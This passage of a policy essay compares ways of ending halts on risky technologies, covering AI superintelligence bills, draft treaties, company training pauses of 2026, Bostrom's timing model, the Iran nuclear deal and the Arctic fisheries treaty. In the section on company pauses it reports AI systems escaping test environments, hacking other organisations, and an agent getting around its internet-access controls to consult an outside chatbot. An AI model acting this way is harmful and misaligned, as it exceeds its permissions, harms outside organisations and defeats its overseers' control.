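The pause would end when the American regulator was ready, regardless of what other countries did. The department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the pause could end without one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Their concern is reasonable, since a foreign developer could catch up in the two or three years it took to set up a department. But tying the pause to an agreement would have let foreign governments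 control when American companies could resume.

In December 2026 both bills were still in committee. The Associated Press had reported that they were unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Landes, and Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and original co-sponsor, called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda on its first day in control. Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so even supporters of a permanent ban will have to start again. Sanders intends to reintroduce the legislation that month. President Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

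### Draft treaties

The annual adjustment in the Sanders–Casar bill has a precedent in a draft treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023. The treaty's main provision was a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI system, which governments would review every year. Because such a review concerns the level of the cap, it is a weak route to ending the halt. Its main value is probably to stop the halt from weakening over time.

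A fixed cap on training computation restricts less over time because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every year, then after five years a system trained just below the cap would match one that needs 32 times as much computation today. The treaty would then permit systems that its drafters had meant to prevent, even if every party complied. The cap keeps loosening in this way if governments cannot agree at the yearly review to change it, so supporters of the halt, unusually, need the review to succeed.

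In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, published its own draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and track AI chips to check compliance. The team wants the agreement to hold until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. This termination condition is based on safety assurance, and it is demanding because better science cannot by itself remove the risk of misuse or of conflict between states. The team concedes that advances in AI could make the limits less effective, so the halt could gradually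 lose its effect, as a cap does when nobody updates it.

Unlike domestic laws, treaties also allow members to withdraw. If either the United States or China left such a coalition, the other would have little reason to stay, so the halt would last only as long as both governments wanted it. Still, a treaty with no end date has an advantage over New START, which ended because its one extension had run out. A government that wanted to leave would have to say so and take the blame.

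The notice period for withdrawal matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to give three months' notice. Building a nuclear arsenal from nothing takes far longer, but a state that already had enough chips could complete much of a large training run in that time. Other members would want enough notice to respond, or to confirm that the departing state no longer had the hardware.

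### The company pauses of 2026

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes three companies' pledges to stop under certain conditions. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models that outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 Meta and OpenAI wrote that they would halt development in similar circumstances. All three pledges describe when a pause would begin. By implication, each pause would end once the company decided its safeguards were adequate.

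A company can also withdraw its pledge to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

The pauses followed a series of security failures that summer, in which AI systems at several companies broke out of their test environments and hacked into other organisations. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of this type stayed on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). A two-week limit works like an expiry date. Outsiders know when to expect training to resume, but not whether the company will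 have fixed the problem by then.

Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had paused higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks and had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations. The length of the pause was approximate, and it was up to Anthropic to decide when to resume.

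OpenAI set a condition for ending its next pause. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its "most capable models". The Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), that the company would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Unlike the August time limit, this condition ties the end of the pause to the reason for it. But it depends on OpenAI's own confidence, which outsiders can check only if the company publishes the safeguards and the evidence that they work. A competitor's new release could also make it easier for OpenAI to feel confident.

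Sanders's office wrote on 3 September that none of the three companies had taken "meaningful steps" to honour its pledge. That judgment was harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced pauses by then, though these covered only some training and lasted weeks. Under the sponsors' bill, companies would not control when a halt ended. Individuals who recklessly breached some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, whereas a company that cuts short its own voluntary pause risks mainly its reputation.

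Company leaders have described another kind of pause, which depends on what their rivals do. According to the findings in S. 4214, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. A pause on those terms would end when any important participant resumed, regardless of what anyone had learned about safety. Participants would also need a way to find out that a rival had restarted, and without inspections a rumour might be enough to end the pause.

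### The texts and pauses compared

The table sets out the device and the default in each case.

| Halt | What would end it | Device | Who judges | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months passing | Minimum term, with no last day | Each laboratory, unless governments step in | Laboratories can restart after six months |
| Metzinger, 2021 | The year 2050, or a decision to repeal earlier or continue | Expiry date, with research to refine the ban | Left open | Ends in 2050 |
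| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Termination condition | Left open | Continues |
| S. 4214, construction halt | Laws that meet the listed aims, one of which ends the halt | Termination condition, with quarterly reports | Congress | Continues |
| S. 4214, export halt | Comparable laws in the importing country | Termination condition, country by country | The commerce secretary, who enforces it | Continues |
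| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, ban | Repeal | None; permanent | Congress | Continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | A staffed department with rules | Termination condition, then licensing | No official named in the sponsors' one-page summary | Continues |
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty, 2023 | A decision by governments to lift the cap | Scheduled yearly review of the threshold | Governments | The cap stays but weakens |
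| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, 2025 | AI development that can proceed without the named risks | Termination condition | Governments | Continues, though its limits may weaken |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Two weeks passing | Expiry date | OpenAI | Ends |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Several weeks passing | Approximate period | Anthropic | Anthropic's choice |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Confidence in additional safeguards | Termination condition | OpenAI | Continues |

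## Whether automatic expiry defeats a halt based on missing safety assurance

Most proposals to halt advanced AI have no end date. Some of their supporters simply want a very long halt, but there is also an argument of principle against putting an expiry date on any halt based on missing safety assurance.

1. The halt is right for as long as nobody has shown that the technology is safe.
2. The arrival of a date is not evidence of safety.
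3. Automatic expiry lifts the halt on that date, whatever the evidence.
4. Expiry therefore permits the technology in the very circumstances that justified halting it.

If Parliament's ban on product X expires at the end of 2034, the product will become legal even if researchers have learned nothing more about harm Y. This objection to automatic expiry does not apply to a halt meant to give officials time to write rules.

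Almost everyone would agree that reaching an expiry date is not evidence of safety, though a deadline may prompt people to look for some. The argument's other steps are easier to dispute, because there may be good reasons to end a halt before anyone has proved the technology safe, and ending a halt does not always make the technology legal.

### The cost of waiting

A halt deprives people of whatever the technology would have given them, and that loss grows every year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait for AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom, who is known for his work on the dangers of such AI, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that it might cure.

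His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 years of life. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, expected remaining life is 1,400 × (1 − *x*) years. This exceeds 40 years if *x* is below 97 per cent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

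Launching later may be better still, because safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's equations imply that waiting longer is better only while that risk is above (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). The table applies this to several values of *r*, giving equal weight to present and future years.

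| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model is when the chance of killing everyone is still 19 per cent. No regulator would call that safety assurance. On these assumptions, a halt that lasted until somebody proved superintelligence safe would last far too long, and the first step of the argument would be false.

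The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. He also doubts that it reflects what living people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but Häggström wants it from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

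In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not defend the focus on existing people as the correct stance, though it might form part of a better one. The choice matters a great deal because Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if it lowers the risk of extinction. Legislators usually care about people not yet born, so they would probably tolerate much less risk than the table suggests. They would still tolerate some, since they accept small risks from medicines and aircraft. The first step therefore needs a weaker standard than proof, which is that a halt is right while the danger of going ahead outweighs the losses from waiting.

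Bostrom, a strong advocate of short delays, prefers a decision based on evidence over a date chosen in advance. In a later model, he supposes that nobody knows how dangerous the first superintelligent system will be. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a dangerous system is more likely to fail a test. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly, which he notes no fixed delay can do.

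Whether an expiry date allows enough time also depends on how fast safety research works, which nobody has measured. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI milestones by no more than 12 months. In his scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At the speed he assumes, that takes at least 17 months even if the developer uses all its computing power for safety. The limit on delays allows 30 months in total. If safety research were half as productive, it would need at least 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of the promises. The inputs come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the months themselves mean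 little, but a legislator who picks an expiry date has to make the same guess about research speed, usually without writing it down.

### When nobody can meet the standard

Opponents of a long AI pause argue that developers may never meet a safety standard. Many researchers worry most about an AI that hides its aims even under close examination. If such an AI could pass every test, no test result would prove a model safe, and a halt that required proof could last for decades. Each year, better chips and methods would also let smaller groups train a given system, so governments would have to watch more people and machines, and enforcement would become more intrusive.

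Bostrom lists becoming permanent among the ways a pause could backfire, and explains how this could happen without anyone planning it. When the day for release comes, people may think "not today", like a swimmer reluctant to enter cold water, and then think the same on the next date. The people in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with little to lose by waiting a few more decades. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

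If no developer could ever meet the condition, a halt without an end date is a ban, and its supporters have to justify giving up the technology's benefits altogether. Supporters of a five-year pause only have to show that five years of safety are worth five years of lost benefits. The four-step argument cannot justify a ban, because it leaves out what is lost by waiting.

Some people accept a halt with no expiry date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom thinks they would eventually want superintelligence after a very long delay. Others would never allow AI above certain levels, a position that Finke attributes to Anthony Aguirre. Supporters of such bans can reply that if decades of research have failed to show that superintelligence would spare humanity, the reason for the ban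 is as good as it was at the start. This reply is strong if a harmless system could have passed the test, but much weaker if the standard demands something no research could deliver, because a harmless system would then fail too.

Countries can legally end a treaty even if it has no end date. Finke notes that under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, all the parties together can end a treaty at any time. A single party usually cannot withdraw from a treaty without an exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A government can also invoke an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances, though the convention defines this narrowly. Finke suggests this might apply to an AI treaty if a country outside it came close to building more advanced AI than its members had. Ending a treaty ban by unanimous agreement or through a legal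 dispute would be much harder than repealing a national law.

### Deadlines, stockpiles and missing systems

A deadline can produce evidence sooner, because officials who must defend a halt in 2034 have a reason to pay for studies in 2031. But if the halt expires automatically, a developer who expects it to lapse gains nothing by proving its product safe, since the product will become legal anyway. The research is left to the halt's supporters, who usually have neither the product nor the developer's money.

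Developers can also use a halt to prepare for its end. Finke warns that companies confident of expiry could prepare to expand during the last part of a halt, so governments might have to restrict the preparations as well. AI developers would most obviously prepare by buying chips. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. On these assumptions, a developer would have sixteen times as much computing power after a two-year halt and could do research four times as fast. Bostrom fears that such a build-up would make AI progress after a halt more explosive and riskier than if development had continued steadily.

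The build-up happens under any halt that lets companies keep buying chips, including one with a termination condition. A published end date makes the build-up easier to plan for, since investors know when the chips will start to earn money. But the extra computing power could also make the restart safer. Gan calculates that a developer starting a year late could follow its original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and use much of the rest for safety research. Few companies would do this voluntarily while rivals moved faster. A regulator could require it, but only if some rule remained in force after the halt.

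Researchers may also need the halted systems themselves to do the safety work. Bostrom expects this work to go only moderately fast before superintelligent systems exist, because nobody can yet test the methods that will produce them. Once developers have a real system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, before research slows as the easier problems run out. He therefore advises moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before release. If he is right, a halt on building such systems could prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to end it. Some lawyers make a similar argument about reflecting sunlight, saying that only full deployment could show its effects.

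That advice depends on developers being able to keep a finished system under control while they study it. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives reasons to doubt this in *The Closing Window* (2026). He notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a handful can run it afterwards. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up only about a terabyte in the largest openly available models and fit on a cheap portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody has found a way to prove to another government that a developer has deleted them all, so it might be impossible to withdraw the system that Bostrom wants to study.

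Neither author has shown that he is right about systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can still do much without settling this disagreement, because existing models can already deceive and evade controls, and a halt on more powerful models would not stop anyone from studying these. But legislators who think the missing evidence can come only from the forbidden system should say so when they impose the halt. They could then decide whether to allow supervised experiments, instead of setting an end date by which nobody can gather that evidence.

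### What the law allows after expiry

When a halt expires automatically, the technology becomes permitted only if no other rule blocks it. In New Zealand, developers of genetically modified organisms still needed a regulator's approval after the halt expired. In California, the halt was the only rule against facial recognition on police body cameras, so its expiry permitted that use.

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, so an AI halt that expired automatically would return developers to voluntary promises. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on stopping AI systems already in use, describes a case in which a government suspended a model after someone demonstrated a way around its safeguards, then restored it in stages that depended on evidence. The article finds that current rules for stopping AI barely address this kind of reopening.

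Defenders of expiry dates also argue that a well-justified halt will win its renewal votes, as Switzerland's crop halt always has. On this view, a halt would lapse only if legislators no longer wanted it, as should happen in a democracy.

This fairly describes some renewals, but a halt can also lapse while a majority wants to keep it, because one house or a president withheld consent. Such a lapse does not mean that legislators weighed the drawbacks of delay and accepted the remaining risk, which would have been a legitimate reason to end the halt. But if the majority can restore the halt a few months later, the lapse may not matter much.

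### Whether legislators can reverse a lapse

Congress could have restored the offshore drilling ban in 2009, before companies had built much in the newly opened waters. Other technologies allow less time to restore a halt. A new halt cannot undo the spread of a modified organism through wild populations or of a dangerous virus through a city.

Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. He assumes they would use the limits in his institute's draft treaty, with AI chips gathered into monitored data centres. He identifies fifteen developments that would make such a system harder or impossible, and judges whether governments could undo each one.

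| Could governments undo it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI that need far less computing power; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can run and copy itself without people |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; new chip factories that nobody monitors; training spread across small sites; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI; a more divided world |
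| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; lack of enforcement |

A lapse could matter quickly because training methods are improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would, if it lasted just as long, take about 11,000 after two years at the slower rate and about 28 at the faster one. A government can find a building with 11,000 chips, but it cannot search every building that might hold 28. Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that could be modified to cause great harm or used to build a harmful successor. If a company trained such a model during a three-month lapse, a new law could not undo the training.

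He also argues that nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance, because researchers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. This undermines the idea that legislators could let a halt lapse and restore it at the first sign of trouble.

The classification is one author's judgment, and he works for an institute that wants a worldwide halt. He concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Several of the losses could also happen during a halt. Chips can spread through smuggling and legal sales, scientists can publish better methods, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts. His warning therefore applies to halts that restrict too little as well as to halts that lapse.

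People who favour speed can rightly answer that delay also does irreversible harm, because some people will die waiting for a cure, and the comparison should count those deaths. But a legislature that has kept a halt too long can still limit the loss by lifting it, while there may be nothing left to restore if a halt lapses too soon. The comparison would change only if the halt itself became irreversible, which Bostrom fears could happen under a strict global regime that left no country free to continue.

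For treaties, there is a separate reason to set a date. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that a mutual pause becomes harder to sustain as computing power grows. He models a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the rival cheats, the leader must discover it and restart its own programme before the rival catches up. A rival that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of mutual compliance it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it has more computing power.

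Gan then asks how much inspection would deter cheating. In his example, a country gains 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 from the open race that follows if its rival discovers the cheating in time. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent. Inspectors have to reach that chance before the rival catches up, so they must work faster as the available time shrinks, and eventually inspections cost more than either country gains from the pause. In the example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the limit to 31.8 months, while verified safety research by both countries extends it to 25.5.

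Gan made up the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides them, so nobody should use them to set a treaty's length. The general result, that a fixed set of inspections becomes less adequate each year, is more believable. It could justify a scheduled restart, since governments may prefer ending the treaty in an orderly way to racing in secret, or a date by which they must pay for better inspections. If the treaty simply lapsed on that date, both countries would get the open race they had signed it to avoid.

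### The Iran nuclear deal

The best-known dispute about expiry dates concerns Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit the programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent, a level suited to power stations, or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. A weapon needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. For ten years Iran would run only about 5,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The limits existed because other governments could not be sure that Iran's intentions were peaceful, so the argument against expiry applies closely to them.

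Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, complained to the US Congress in March 2015, during the talks, that the restrictions on Iran's nuclear programme would end automatically in about a decade, whatever Iran's government did. He wanted a termination condition instead of an expiry date, with the restrictions continuing until Iran stopped attacking its neighbours, supporting terrorism and threatening to destroy Israel. President Obama conceded part of the complaint in a radio interview that April, when he said that after about 13 years the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero.

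The deal's defenders answered that several obligations would never expire. Iran had pledged never to seek a nuclear weapon, and it would remain bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. Permanent rules would therefore apply after the limits ended, as licensing can follow a halt. Defenders also thought Iran would never have accepted permanent limits. American officials estimated that Iran could produce material for a bomb within two or three months without a deal, and that the limits would lengthen this to at least a year. A president who distrusted Iran in 2030 would have the same options Obama had in 2015, along with 15 more years of inspection reports.

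The hand-over to the permanent rule was the weaker part of this answer. The rule would have stayed the same on paper but become much easier to break, because inspectors can report a violation, but their report is of little use if the country could finish a bomb's worth of material within weeks. The comparison with having no deal was stronger, because a temporary limit is better than none if a permanent one can't be obtained. The four-step argument assumes that legislators can choose how a halt ends, but a negotiator facing another government often cannot.

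The main limits never reached their end dates. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, calling the expiry dates unacceptable, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. So nobody learned what Iran would have done with a large legal programme in 2031. The dates did harm the deal, perhaps more than its defenders had expected, because they gave opponents a reason to abandon it 13 years early. Defenders can reply that the withdrawal itself removed the limits that critics feared losing in 2031.

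Smaller provisions did expire on time. A United Nations embargo on arms sales to Iran was due to end in October 2020. That August, the United States asked the Security Council to extend it, but only two of the fifteen members voted in favour. Iran was by then well over its enrichment limits, but the embargo lapsed on schedule because the date did not depend on Iran's behaviour.

The deal treated the return of UN sanctions differently. Any participant could formally complain that another was seriously breaking the agreement. The Security Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. The power to restore sanctions this way was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the parties adopted the deal.

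By the summer of 2025 Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's enrichment sites, and inspectors could no longer check a stockpile they had estimated at about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors and returned to negotiations. When they judged that Iran had not done enough, they made the formal complaint on 28 August. In September a draft Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed, and the sanctions returned on 28 September, three weeks before the deadline. Iran, Russia and China refused to accept the sanctions' return and declared on 18 October that the UN's resolution on the deal had ended.

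The approaching deadline forced three governments to decide, as Alexander Hamilton would have expected. They succeeded because the sanctions could return without a fresh vote, in which Russia or China could have vetoed them. By November, their power to restore the sanctions would have expired, however much uranium Iran had. But the deadline produced neither inspections nor agreement on what was still in force, and the main facts about Iran's stockpile were harder to establish that autumn than when the deal began.

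### The version that survives

Legislators have reason to keep a halt while, on the best evidence they have, the danger of allowing the technology outweighs what is lost by forbidding it. This standard is better than the original argument's, which asked too much by requiring proof of safety before a halt could end. Reaching the expiry date does not settle the comparison, though the losses from waiting may well have grown by then. If the halt lapses because nobody voted, the technology goes ahead without anyone having made the comparison.

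This version of the argument is strongest when no other rule covers the technology and a mistaken release would be hard to reverse. Advanced AI plausibly meets both conditions in the United States today, though the second rests on judgments such as Barnett's. The argument is weak when a working licensing system would apply after the halt expires, or when legislators could easily restore the halt. It also fails when opponents will accept only a temporary halt, because refusing an expiry date would then mean having no halt.

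Even where the argument succeeds, it counts only against letting a halt end because legislators did nothing. It gives them no reason to avoid a scheduled review at which they must examine the evidence, hear from people harmed by the delay, and vote in public on whether to continue. It supports such a review, because a halt based on weighing the technology's risks against the losses from delay can stop being right without anyone proving the technology safe. A condition for ending the halt that mentions only safety would miss this. If product X turned out to cure a common cancer, the case for the halt would weaken even if nobody had learned anything new about harm Y, and somebody would need the authority and the occasion to say so.

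## Choosing the default, and designs that combine several devices

Legislators who promise to vote on a halt may still fail to decide, because the two houses disagree or an election intervenes. The halt then lapses or continues, depending on the default in the law. Drafters choosing that default have to weigh the harm of a dangerous technology going ahead because nobody renewed the halt against the harm of a safe one staying off the market because nobody lifted it.

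### What each default costs

Suppose 31 December 2034 is the only date on which Parliament can renew or lift a halt on product X. Let *p* be the chance that researchers have shown the product to be safe by then. If they have not, the halt should continue, and *r* is the chance that Parliament renews it. If they have, the halt should end, and *s* is the chance that Parliament lifts it. *L* is the average loss from lifting the halt when the product has not been shown to be safe. For example, if an unproven product has a one in ten chance of causing damage of 1,000, *L* is 100. *C* is the loss from keeping the halt for another term when the product has been shown to be safe.

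If the halt expires unless Parliament renews it, a loss occurs when the product is unproven and the renewal fails, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L*. If the halt continues unless Parliament lifts it, a loss occurs when the product is safe and the repeal fails, so the expected loss is *p*(1 − *s*)*C*. The table uses *r* = 0.7, *s* = 0.4, *L* = 100 and *C* = 10.

| Chance that safety has been shown (*p*) | Expected loss if silence ends the halt | Expected loss if silence continues it | Break-even *C*/*L* |
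|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 24 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4.8 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 5.4 | 0.056 |

Setting the two losses equal gives the break-even ratio in the last column, *C*/*L* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / *p*(1 − *s*). Expiry is the better default only when the true ratio is higher. At *p* = 0.2, the loss from a needless extra term would have to be twice the loss from a wrongful release. With *C* at a tenth of *L*, as here, expiry becomes the better default once *p* passes 83 per cent. The argument that a date is not evidence of safety is therefore a weaker reason to avoid expiry when legislators expect more evidence by the date. Legislators who think proof is too strict a standard can read *p* as the chance that the halt has stopped being worthwhile, without changing the formulas.

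All these numbers are invented. Nobody has measured *r* or *s* for any legislature, and both probably vary a lot depending on who loses money from the halt.

The formulas also assume that Parliament never overrides a default that is right. In practice it might renew a needless halt out of habit, as the Swiss parliament may have done. At *p* = 0.9, if Parliament renewed the halt 27 per cent of the time when the product was safe, the cost of expiry would rise from 3 to about 5.4, and expiry would lose its whole advantage. Parliament might also repeal a halt on an unproven product. At *p* = 0.2, it would have to do so 28 per cent of the time to make the continuing default as costly as expiry. Heavy lobbying could make repeal that common, but a legislature under that pressure would probably be bad at renewing halts too.

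*L* depends mainly on whether anyone can repair the damage. Calderwood and Ulmer (2023), in *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium*, describe a case in which nobody could repair it. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union restricted foreign fishing in their parts of the Bering Sea, and the displaced fleets found a large stock of pollock in the "Donut Hole", the international water in the middle. They caught 181,200 tonnes in 1984 and more than 1.4 million in 1989. American fisheries managers called for a moratorium in 1988. Other governments were reluctant, partly because international experts thought the stock was still large and partly because neither coastal country had closed its own pollock fishery, which made the request look self-serving.

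By 1992 the fleets could catch only about 10,000 tonnes. In 1994 six countries signed a convention to halt the fishing, but in 2007 the stock was still at about 12 per cent of its 1988 peak. With a halt from 1988 to 1991, the fleets would have given up roughly four million tonnes of fish, many of which they could have caught later if the halt had proved needless. Without it, they lost the fishery. At the other extreme, when Congress let its offshore drilling ban lapse in 2008, it could have restored the ban within months with little loss, so *L* was small.

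### How long each term should last

Every expiry date is another chance for a halt to lapse. Suppose a halt ought to last 20 years and its supporters have a 90 per cent chance of winning each renewal vote. With one-year terms, the halt must be renewed 19 times, and the chance that it lasts the full 20 years is 0.9^19, or about 14 per cent. With five-year terms it needs three renewals, and the chance is about 73 per cent. With ten-year terms it needs one, and the chance is 90 per cent.

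This exaggerates the difference somewhat. Legislators who will grant one more year may refuse five, and the majority that renews a halt this year is likely to renew it next year, so the votes are not independent. Still, supporters would need about a 98.3 per cent chance of winning each yearly vote to match the five-year figure.

Longer terms have a drawback too. If a halt stops being justified at a random moment, it will continue for half a term on average before it next comes up for renewal, or six months with yearly terms and two and a half years with five-year ones. Drafters can shorten that delay by requiring a review every year within a five-year term and letting Parliament lift the halt after any of them. If the halt is needless from the start and Parliament has a 40 per cent chance of lifting it at each review, the chance that it survives all four reviews before the expiry date is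 about 13 per cent. This calculation again treats the votes as independent, but a House that refused to lift the halt in 2031 would often refuse in 2032.

### The Arctic fisheries agreement

Ice used to cover the international waters around the North Pole all year, and nobody has ever fished there commercially. As the ice retreated, governments agreed not to start until they knew more. Ten parties signed their treaty in Greenland in 2018, and it came into force on 25 June 2021. Five of them have coasts on the Arctic Ocean: the United States, Russia, Canada, Norway and Denmark, which acts for Greenland and the Faroes. The other five are Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union.

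The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, published by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, combines all four devices. It lasts 16 years and then continues in successive five-year periods. The parties may allow commercial fishing only under rules from a recognised regional fisheries body or under interim rules they write together. They must run a joint research programme and meet at least every two years to consider whether the fish stocks could support a fishery.

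The first term of the Arctic fisheries agreement was a compromise. Dialogue Earth's *Landmark Arctic fisheries agreement enters into force* explains that the five countries whose waters surround the area wanted a longer halt, while the Asian parties and the European Union, whose fleets look for new places to fish, wanted a shorter one.

The five-year extensions are automatic unless a party objects, either in writing at least six months before the term ends or at the last meeting before it ends. A single objection ends the halt for everyone. If each of the ten parties had a 5 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the halt would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving its first extension. If the treaty had required two objections, the chance would be about 91 per cent. Making continuation the default therefore protects a halt much less when any one member can end it.

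The parties decide matters of substance by consensus, meaning that no party formally objects. Until the first term ends in June 2037, Canada could block a proposal by the other nine to write interim rules for commercial fishing. At that point, Japan could end the halt by objecting, even if the other nine wanted to keep it. Countries that want to fish therefore have little bargaining power now but will have a great deal as 2037 approaches, when they can threaten to object unless the others open talks on a fisheries body. Canada could not block all commercial fishing before then, because the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission already has authority over part of the area and fishing under its rules would be lawful.

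A dissatisfied party can also leave at any time with six months' notice, but the others remain bound, whereas an objection releases every fleet at once. The parties would then still have a general duty under the law of the sea to cooperate on conservation, but no catch limits would apply in most of the area unless they had agreed on a replacement.

The treaty has already stayed in force through one missed deadline. Its parties had three years, until 25 June 2024, to write rules for exploratory fishing, which is small-scale fishing to find out whether a commercial fishery could work. According to WWF's *Fishing in the Central Arctic Ocean must wait*, they failed to agree on whether all parties must approve each fishing plan, how to make vessels comply and which ecosystems to protect. Oceans North's *Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement meeting ends with step forward for conservation* (2024)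 reports that they instead confirmed nobody could fish, even on an exploratory basis, until they finished the rules.

They did not finish in 2025 either. CAOFA's *Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2025), the official report of the Tromsø meeting, records a draft still full of bracketed text and a decision to continue negotiating. The parties still had no rules when they met in Brussels in June 2026, according to WWF's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean*. Because the halt continues by default, the delay has not let any vessels in. It does hold up one source of evidence, though scientists may still catch fish for research. The scientific group's chairman also told the Tromsø meeting that the research programme needed more money, ships and people from the parties.

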